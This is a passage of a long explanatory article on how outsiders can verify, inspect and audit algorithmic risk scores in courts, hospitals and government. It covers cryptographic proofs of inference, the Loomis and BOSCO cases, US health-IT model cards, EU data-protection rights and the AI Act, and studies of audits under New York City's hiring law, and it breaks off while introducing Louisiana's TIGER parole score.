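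Sable does not hide the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. This is harmless if the weights are already public. But the proofs also reveal parts of the model's calculation on the patient's notes, so only people entitled to see those notes should receive the proofs.

Operators can save money by proving only a random sample of a model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for selected layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes only milliseconds on a model for which an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. At the default settings of Song's system, an operator could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering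 that limit to a tenth makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

### What the proof does not cover

Full proofs like these require whole-number arithmetic, so the provable version of a model is yet another copy with slightly different behaviour. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Neither figure is evidence about bias. Auditors would have to test the whole-number version, and the hospital would have to use that version for its patients. (Song's system avoids the conversion by checking ordinary arithmetic within a tolerance for rounding.)

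A proof may also cover less of the answer than people assume. By default, FlashProve checks a single token. It does not check random word choices, and a reply that the operator has cut short passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It also requires the checker to see the entire prompt, so a proof made with hidden instructions would fail.

No proof of this kind shows whether the input is true. If a clerk enters a conviction that belongs to somebody else, the operator can still produce a valid proof of the resulting score. Song explicitly excludes the truth of anything the model gets from outside tools. The proof also does not show what data the model was trained on or whether the model is fair. Proofs about training are a separate line of work, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has tested on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

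An operator could easily include the cut-off in the proved calculation, since applying it only means comparing two numbers. Cryptography cannot show what a judge or doctor then does with the flag, so that requires a log of their decisions.

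## Who has a legal right to look inside

Logs and proofs are useful only to people who have access to them. An agency could keep a complete record of its scores and still refuse to show people their own. Whether the refusal is lawful depends on who is asking and where. Defendants rely on constitutional law and the rules of evidence, journalists on freedom-of-information law, hospitals on certification rules and contracts, and people in the European Union mainly on data protection law.

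### Defendants: the Loomis decision

Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013 in a car used in a shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016.

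Loomis mainly complained that he could not check the accuracy of a score when the company kept the calculation secret. The court answered that the score drew on public records and his own answers, and that he could check both in his copy of the report. Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while the law entitled him to a sentence based on his own case. The court accepted that this might be a problem if a score decided the sentence, but Loomis's judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that this made the predictions more accurate, and that he had not shown the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

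Letting defendants check their answers solves only half of the secrecy problem. Glenn Rodríguez checked his COMPAS form, as the court suggested, and found a wrong answer, but this was no use to him because he couldn't see how the score was calculated. A defendant who can confirm his age but can't see how much it affects the score also has no way to argue that it counts too much.

The court did attach conditions. A sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

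- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin
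- its developers did not design it for sentencing

Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. They may, however, use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison. These uses seem hard to separate, because a judge who diverts some people for their low scores has used the score to help decide who goes to prison.

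*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that the warnings would not make judges properly sceptical. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without indicating how strong those criticisms are, and most judges cannot work that out for themselves. Judges are also under pressure to use such tools. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the court's result but wrote that its lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from the company that makes it.

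The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### The argument against a trade secret privilege

A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold relevant evidence. In People v. Chubbs (2015), a California appeals court applied a privilege for trade secrets and let the maker of TrueAllele withhold its source code from a man charged with murder. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege.

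Her argument starts from the purpose of trade secret law, which is to stop competitors from taking unfair advantage of a company's work. A defence expert isn't a competitor, and a judge can issue a protective order to keep the material secret. Courts routinely do this in commercial lawsuits, where the person who sees the secret may well work for a rival. The privilege therefore adds very little protection against theft, and mainly keeps relevant evidence from someone who may go to prison.

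Wexler also objects to the usual test, which requires defendants to show that they need the material before they can get it. Defendants often can't do this. Before Nathan Adams read the code of New York's DNA program, he could hardly have told a judge that it contained a function that discarded data.

Companies reply that code might leak, and that they would have less reason to develop forensic software if courts could order them to disclose it. So far, there is little evidence of the second problem. New Jersey courts have let defence experts read the code of both TrueAllele and STRmix under protective orders, and both programs are still on sale.

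Protective orders can keep one expert's findings from helping other defendants, though. In the Caneiro case, Adams said that confidentiality terms prevented him from describing flaws he had seen in earlier reviews. Wexler's remedy would give one defendant's expert access to the code, but the next defendant might have to start over.

Idaho went further in 2019 with a law on pretrial risk assessment tools. The public may inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that a builder used to develop or validate a tool. Defendants may review every calculation behind their own scores, and neither the builder nor the user may claim trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. These rights are close to what Rodríguez needed, but the law covers only tools that courts use to decide on bail and conditions of release, so it would not have helped him at a parole hearing or Loomis at sentencing.

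### A federal rule about reliability

The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has proposed Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence. It published the text in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the reliability test for expert testimony. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. A new rule needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

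The rule would probably change little for risk scores or DNA software. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, where courts use risk scores. Laboratories normally present DNA results through an expert, who already has to pass the existing test. The rule also wouldn't require anyone to disclose code, and judges have admitted results from DNA programs with secret code many times under similar tests.

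### The public: Spain's BOSCO case

Freedom-of-information law gives access to people who have no case of their own. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to determine which households qualify for help with their electricity bills. In 2018, Civio, a Spanish organisation that does journalism and campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the program's source code.

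The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the release of technical documentation and test results but not the code, which it considered protected intellectual property. Civio reported the same year that BOSCO contained significant errors that prevented eligible people from getting the subsidy, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

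Civio went to court and lost in 2021 and again in 2024. The government's evidence on security consisted of two technical assessments. In one, a ministry official warned that somebody could use the code to mine cryptocurrency at the ministry or reach applicants' personal data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre said that opening any source code would create vulnerabilities. Both courts accepted this evidence, but Spain's Supreme Court did not, and in a judgment signed on 9 September 2025 it ordered the government to give Civio the code.

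On intellectual property, the judges found that the government had alleged only a possible harm and never explained what it would be. They also considered the protection weaker here because a public body owned the program and was not trying to sell it.

The judges accepted that publishing code can carry security risks, but said that designers can generally foresee these and build the software to withstand them. They reasoned that if the expert from the Cryptologic Centre were right, nobody could ever obtain the source code of any public program. In their view, the lower courts should have weighed the risks of releasing this particular program. They added that outside scrutiny may improve security, since more people are looking for weaknesses, and cited Spain's contact-tracing app, Radar Covid, as an example. They also agreed with Civio that releasing a program's rules does not mean releasing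 the data of the people it assesses.

The court weighed these risks against the importance of what BOSCO does. The program makes the decision itself instead of advising an official, and it gives applicants no explanation. An error in its code can deny the subsidy to thousands of applicants, while a clerk's mistake affects one. Spain also had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

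Civio's claim that the ruling now applies to any program public administrations use to make decisions affecting citizens may be too broad. The court requires judges to weigh the risks in each case, and it based part of its reasoning on public ownership. A company that sold risk scores to a Spanish agency would have a stronger claim to secrecy than the ministry had, although the points about automatic vetoes and multiplied errors would apply to it equally.

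Civio won the right to BOSCO's source code, but its public archive of the case doesn't include the code or any findings from it. The archive does include the judgment, BOSCO's functional analysis and its use cases. Civio hopes the code will show whether there are further errors. So far it has reported only the errors from 2019, which it found without the code.

### Hospitals: 31 facts about a prediction

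A hospital that buys a risk score may know little more about it than the patients do. The California Department of Justice (2026) began asking hospitals about their commercial decision tools in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information about the models was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data, but they did not report checking whether this affected bias. A model that never uses race can still put Black patients at a disadvantage, as the care-management algorithm did.

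A federal rule has dealt with part of this problem since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, reported that 96 per cent of hospitals had it in 2021. Under the rule, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in healthcare, summarises what they cover:

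- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Officials called this a model card and compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to have a process for managing the risks of their predictive tools.

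The attributes are a developer's own statements, so they are a starting point for an audit and cannot replace one. They could still have helped hospitals that adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model before the rule existed. A label describing the model's target variable would have given a hospital good reason to ask whether the alerts would come too late. The hospital could also have compared the published accuracy with its own results, much as the Michigan researchers later did.

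### Why the agency is removing the label

In October 2026, ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty from 28 December. The agency had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule drops 14 and revises seven. ONC therefore gave up much of its plan but still removed the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that the rule keeps the privacy and security requirements.

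Its main reason is that clinicians do not use them. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC wrote that most clinicians lack the time or technical background, and that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to provide such information, and that removing the burden would encourage innovation. It cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule adds that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal anti-discrimination rules.

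The agency estimates the savings from the whole rule at about $108 million a year, or $1.55 billion over all future years. These figures don't show how much the model cards alone cost.

There is little evidence about use of the cards. The claim about clinicians came from the software developers, and the proposal cites a letter from their trade body, the EHR Association (2026). The association later said it was pleased that the final rule had adopted a number of its recommendations. The duty was also less than a year old when the agency proposed to end it. The lack of public evidence that anyone opened a card is unsurprising, since hospitals have no reason to publish it.

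Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were for the committees that buy tools and check their safety, not for a doctor on a night shift. These commenters seem to have the best objection, because they accept the agency's main factual claim but deny that it matters.

The California Department of Justice added that hospitals have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. This duty comes from the same federal rules against discrimination that the agency now relies on, and it is harder to meet if sellers do not have to disclose those inputs. As evidence of demand, the letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90 per cent of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important.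 This is weak evidence, since members of such a group are likely to say so. The letter also does not describe any hospital that rejected or changed a tool because of a model card.

After 28 December, a hospital can still ask for the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that needs one company's records software may have to accept whatever the company offers. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so another federal agency may not have asked for the same information.

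### People in the EU: an explanation of one decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required and whether a company could refuse by claiming a trade secret.

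The EU's Court of Justice answered both questions in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The credit agency would not properly explain its assessment, claiming that the details were a trade secret.

The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Ewen Harrison's liver-score calculator gave Sarah Meredith similar information.

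The court ruled that a company cannot withhold information from a customer simply by calling it a trade secret. The company must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled that a country cannot pass a law that always puts trade secrets first.

The right has two large gaps for decisions about patients and defendants. The first is that it covers only automated decisions, so a hospital can say that its doctors make the final choice. The court narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, where it held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A triage score might therefore count if the nurse nearly always follows it, but probably not if a doctor treats it as one sign among many.

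The GDPR also does not cover the work of police, prosecutors and criminal courts. A separate directive does, but its right of access does not mention the logic behind a decision. A European applying for a phone contract may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than one whom an algorithm has rated likely to reoffend.

### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, would partly fill both gaps. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including emergency triage, eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, and police assessments of whether someone will reoffend. Developers of such systems must examine their training data for bias, write technical documentation, and tell buyers how accurate the system is. The system must also keep logs automatically.

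People harmed by a decision can ask whoever made it to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if a human made the final decision, and it covers police decisions. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, so a patient might get an explanation of a triage score but not of a scan reading.

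Regulators get much more access. They can see the documentation and the datasets used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have not settled the matter. STRmix's developers would probably approve of leaving the code until last. New York's DNA program is a good argument against doing so, because a regulator who began with tests might never have asked for the code.

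Most of this has not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it may be of little use until those duties start. Private companies' systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

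The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but the exemption does not cover high-risk uses. A hospital that downloads an open-weight language model and uses it for triage has the same duties as a company selling a closed product.

Developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have a separate and more generous exemption. If they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, they need not supply the technical documentation that other developers must give to businesses building on their models. The hospital could therefore be responsible for a triage system while lacking details about the model inside it. These developers must still publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not apply to the most powerful models. Many open-weight models also do not qualify,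 because the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that limit who may use a model or for what purpose.

### What each right would reveal

| Right | Who can use it | What they see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis decision | Defendants and judges in Wisconsin | The defendant's own answers and scores, plus general warnings | The formula stays secret |
| Idaho's 2019 law | Defendants and the public | The defendant's calculation; everybody can see the development and validation data | Pretrial tools only |
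| BOSCO ruling | Anyone who asks a Spanish public body | Source code | Courts weigh the risks case by case |
| US source attributes | Users of certified health software | The developer's description of the tool | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| GDPR | The person whom an automated decision affects | Which data counted, and how | Excludes criminal justice and most decisions that a human really makes |
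| AI Act | Regulators, and people whom a decision harms | Documents, data and sometimes code for regulators; an explanation for the person | Duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |

Idaho's law would most help someone like Rodríguez, who has found one wrong entry, because he could redo the calculation with the right answer. The kind of explanation the EU court described might help him nearly as much if it told him how the right answer would have changed his score. BOSCO's code would let an applicant with some technical help run the same check without asking anyone for an explanation.

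Unequal treatment of groups is much harder to find with rights like these. Neither a single defendant's calculation nor the source code could have shown the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. ProPublica could measure it only because Florida's open-records law covered the scores. Patients' records are confidential, so nobody could get equivalent data from a hospital through an open-records request. Obermeyer and his colleagues relied on one hospital's data, and no law in the table would give an independent researcher the same access to another hospital's.

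## Who does the inspecting, and what they miss

Even when outsiders have a right to examine a system, somebody has to spend weeks doing it, often without pay. Supporters of open software have long expected publication to solve this problem. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people can read a program, somebody will notice each mistake and somebody else will know how to fix it. Spain's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in the BOSCO case. In *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) apply it to healthcare, where they expect published models to attract developers around the world who will improve them.

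Community oversight is inspection by people outside both the maker of a system and the institution that uses it. Raymond's argument for it depends on having enough readers, and there is some evidence about how many a public model gets.

### How many readers a public model gets

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish AI models. Users can suggest a change to a model by sending its owner a pull request. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 456,545 models that were on the site and ready to use in June 2024. Individuals had contributed about 88 per cent of them, and 86 per cent of those had received no pull requests. Only about 5 per cent of all the models were running in an application on the site.

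Pull requests are a crude measure of inspection. The researchers who tested Gemma 3 on pain cases learned a good deal about it without proposing any changes, and most of the half-million models are probably minor variants that no hospital would consider. Still, a few famous models get nearly all the attention, so a hospital that adapts one of them and publishes the result can't assume that anyone will inspect its version.

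The makers' own documentation is thin too. Only 15.9 per cent of the models had a model card that reported any evaluation, and 2.2 per cent had one that described risks, limits or biases. (Chakraborti and colleagues did not count placeholder text such as "More information needed".)

In a subset of 7,092 models with published training data and a known size, developers reported an evaluation for 23 per cent and described risks for 8 per cent. The odds that they described risks were about two and a half times as high for models with a reported evaluation, after adjusting for factors such as team size and popularity. That may only mean that careful developers do both. Developers were no more likely to describe risks for models trained on medical data than for others.

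Competition seems to make this worse. Among 789 language models on a popular leaderboard, developers of higher-scoring models tended to disclose less, and each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with roughly half the odds that the model card described any risks. A hospital that picked its model from the top of the leaderboard could easily get one whose developers had written nothing about its faults.

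### What an inspector needs

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked auditors what hinders their work. They compiled a list of 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures, and received survey answers from 152 people, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. The auditors' two biggest barriers were organisations that did not want an audit and the cost of doing one. Several interviewees blamed lawyers for the organisations' reluctance. A company can say it knew of no discrimination if it has never tested its model for it, but once it finds some, it must fix the problem or risk a lawsuit.

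The survey also asked auditors what they needed but could not get. The last column of the table is a judgement about open models and does not come from the survey.

| What auditors lacked | Share of 43 auditors | Would publishing the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems by a set time | 65% | No |
| Reports of harm after launch | 42% | No |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% | Only for test cases |
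| People who had dealt with the system | 35% | No |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% | Partly |

Publishing a model helps auditors most with technical access. Half of the independent auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while none of the in-house auditors did. Publication also reduces legal risk, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does not need to collect anything from the company's website. One journalist said the biggest barrier to their audits was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prosecutors could use against people who break a website's terms by collecting its data automatically. A federal court has ruled that research into discrimination does not violate the act, but courts disagree about how far the act reaches.

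Skill and money are harder to supply. Only 7 per cent of the auditors surveyed used a standard framework and set of tools, so most audits are custom work, which makes them expensive and hard to compare. Auditors also disclose little of their own work. Most favoured publishing at least some results, but of the 43 asked for a link to their methods, seven gave one, and only four linked to any results. Some said that agreements with clients prevented disclosure.

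The survey is small and mostly American, with one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America. It is also four years old, though nothing in the later studies suggests that access has become much easier.

### The records that privacy law protects

An auditor with a published model can test it on invented patients, but needs real patients' scores and outcomes to measure how often it was wrong about them. Cen and Alur list privacy among the main limits on an auditor's access, along with trade secrets and the auditor's own budget. Even regulators in the EU may handle personal data only as far as their task requires.

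Open-weight models can make this problem worse. When a hospital runs one on its own machines to protect patients' data, only the hospital can see what advice its doctors received, even though anyone can test the published model. This is one reason so many audits of language models use invented cases.

Hospitals could release totals instead of patient records. A hospital could run an outside auditor's program on its files and send back an error table, which has only eight numbers for two groups. Those totals would not identify anyone unless a group is tiny. But the auditor would have to trust the hospital's data, and mistakes in the data can be hard to see in totals. Barenstein needed the date of each person's score to find the mistake in ProPublica's file, and an error table would not include those dates.

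The other solution is to let a few trusted researchers work with the full records under a confidentiality agreement, roughly as Obermeyer and his colleagues did at one hospital. This protects patients and produces better audits, but the hospital chooses its own inspectors, and there are far fewer of them than in the crowd of readers Raymond described.

### What outsiders found and officials missed

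Outsiders have a good record despite all this. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of face recognition, which police use to identify suspects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had regularly tested commercial face-recognition programs for years without comparing their accuracy across demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to differences between groups, the institute found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A defence expert also found the function that discarded data in New York's DNA program after the program had received official approval.

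These official tests missed the flaws because nobody had designed the tests to find them. The institute already had the programs and the photographs, so a bigger budget would not necessarily have helped. Outsiders often start with a different question because they work with the people the errors affect.

Raji and colleagues compared AI audits with audits in other fields, including company accounts, nursing homes and children's toys. All the established systems give auditors some way to see confidential information, and nearly all have specific standards to check against. Outside auditors of AI often have neither. Most proposed laws at the time relied on audits that the company would commission and pay for, which creates a conflict of interest.

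HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue set the scope, put the final report behind a confidentiality agreement, and drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses this danger, known as "audit-washing", where a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so. The market does not obviously correct this problem. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes an industry driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

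### Which audits lead to accountability

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of auditor bring about documented consequences, such as a fine, a new policy or a change to the system. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies.

Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by the American news organisations ProPublica and The Markup led companies to change their practices and prompted legal action. In one case, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners were also effective, often by going to court. Birhane and colleagues found little public evidence that consultancies' audits had any effect. Academic audits often had no clear result either, and few seem to have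 aimed for one. Among papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, about a third mentioned bias in the abstract and 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards journalists. Birhane and colleagues used two of the most prominent news organisations as examples, while their academic sample included hundreds of ordinary conference papers. The sample also left out general journals such as Science, which published the care-management study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Academic work can take years to have an effect, and a consultancy's successes may be confidential.

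Their explanation seems more useful than the ranking. Audits tended to do better when they named a particular system and demanded a particular change, and when somebody then publicised the findings. But Obermeyer and his colleagues got the maker of the care-management algorithm to cooperate without naming it.

Auditors also tend to examine whatever is easiest to measure. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, more than three-quarters of auditors checked a model's accuracy and fairness on data, but only about half checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, gives an example of what this can miss in Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*. As a young data scientist, he helped build a model for the city of Memphis to identify which run-down properties needed investment. The city lacked the money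 to act on the predictions and the staff to keep the website running. An audit of the model's accuracy would have found neither problem. Green later studied tools that passed the usual tests of accuracy and fairness but failed in practice because the people using them misunderstood the output or did not want it.

### When the audited party decides whether the law applies

Governments can make audits compulsory, as New York City did for hiring software in July 2023 with Local Law 144. The law doesn't cover courts or hospitals, but researchers have studied it closely, and a difficulty with it could also arise there.

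New York City employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post the results on their websites. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, though the city's law sets no minimum.

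The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own procedures, and outsiders have no way to check those descriptions.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the results in the autumn of 2023, searching the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

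Nobody can tell from this how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the rule. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market would do worse. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That may be sensible for the client, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a bad result on a public website could help rejected applicants win much more.

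Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, repeated the search on a larger scale. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

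Many of the audits lacked data on race or sex for a large number of applicants, which can change the result. Suppose in the example above another 50 people had not stated their sex, and the tool had selected ten of them. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below the threshold.

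The city's own inspectors did little better than the students. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

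A hospital could use the same loophole by saying that its nurses only consult the triage score, as it might under the GDPR, and a court could say that its judges only consult a risk assessment. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every user of such a tool to register it, however much weight they say they give it, and by keeping the audits in one public place.

### Seeing a system and having power over it

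Some critics think that even careful inspection of a model would change less than supporters hope. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to govern it. An algorithm works within a larger system of people, rules and institutions, so someone who looks only at the code may miss what matters. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody who sees a problem has the authority to fix it, as with the race multiplier in the kidney equation.

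David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute that open releases spread power, because a company can publish a model and still control the computing, data and development tools that others need to build a rival. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which draws on Widder's work, adds that a company may benefit from outsiders' improvements and later stop releasing its models, knowing that few of those outsiders can afford to continue alone. A hospital that downloads such a model can inspect and adapt it but can't make the company remove a bias from the next version, and the hospital's patients have even less say.

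Publication does not lead to change by itself, so both objections are valid on that point, but they are weaker as reasons to keep a system closed. Adams had no authority over New York's laboratory, and the Gender Shades researchers had none over the companies they tested, yet both found problems that the people in charge had missed. The Leadership Conference supports openness for roughly this reason, but insists that open systems follow the same rules on discrimination and testing as closed ones.

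The shortage of skilled readers may also be easing, because AI tools can now do much of the work of reading code, writing test cases and sorting results. Even ordinary automation saves a lot of time. At a minute each, the 40,726 requests in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit would have taken one person about 17 weeks of full-time work by hand. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that streamlines the audits New York requires. They work for a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in the result. They too report problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups it covers.

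Good measurements of how much effort AI saves an auditor are hard to find, but the work of Gerchick and colleagues gives a rough idea of where the savings would come from. They spent much of their time finding reports and copying tables out of awkward documents, and current language models could probably do much of that. No model could recover an audit that an employer had never posted, or the race of an applicant who had declined to state it. As testing becomes easier, access to real records will probably become the main obstacle. More tests will also produce more false alarms.

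### Where affected people have taken part

Most inspectors so far have been experts. In the auditors' survey, 19 of 46 respondents said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two provided documents showing that they had done so. The head of internal audits at a social media company had seen plenty of workshops with sticky notes, which led to a few small changes in products but never to a change in a model, its code or its data.

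Some researchers study the people and institutions around a system. Birhane and colleagues describe workshops in which families and front-line staff discussed the algorithms that child welfare services use. Only about 15 of the 341 academic papers took this broader approach. These studies are good at finding harms that an error table would not include, such as a family's fear of asking for help, but their effect on the systems is usually unclear.

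Affected people have had clearer success in court. Idaho used an algorithm to set benefits for people with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In K.W. v. Armstrong, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction that stopped the resulting cuts. The people who had lost support could show how the formula had affected them to a judge who had the power to stop the state, whereas the patients who objected to the five-year cap in the UK liver score had no way to force a change.

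People can also supply the records that privacy law keeps from auditors. The Markup asked Facebook users to donate their account data, which its reporters used to investigate discriminatory advertising. Patients and defendants could pool their scores wherever they have a right to see them. The pooled scores would be good evidence that a certain mistake occurs, but they wouldn't reliably show how often, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer.

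Most people can realistically take part only by complaining. New York City's own agencies, including its police and child welfare services, also use algorithms, and the State Comptroller has audited how the city oversees them. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still relies on agencies to declare which tools they use, has no complete list, and has no formal process for hearing the public's concerns. The city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to create that process. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing more about the office's work.

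## What happens after a flaw is found

In Louisiana, even a man who helped build a scoring system could not stop the state from using it in a way he opposed.

### A service-planning score that now blocks parole

Calvin Alexander is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences when he got a hearing before Louisiana's parole board, set for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. A scoring system called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, and under a new law only prisoners rated low risk can ask for parole.

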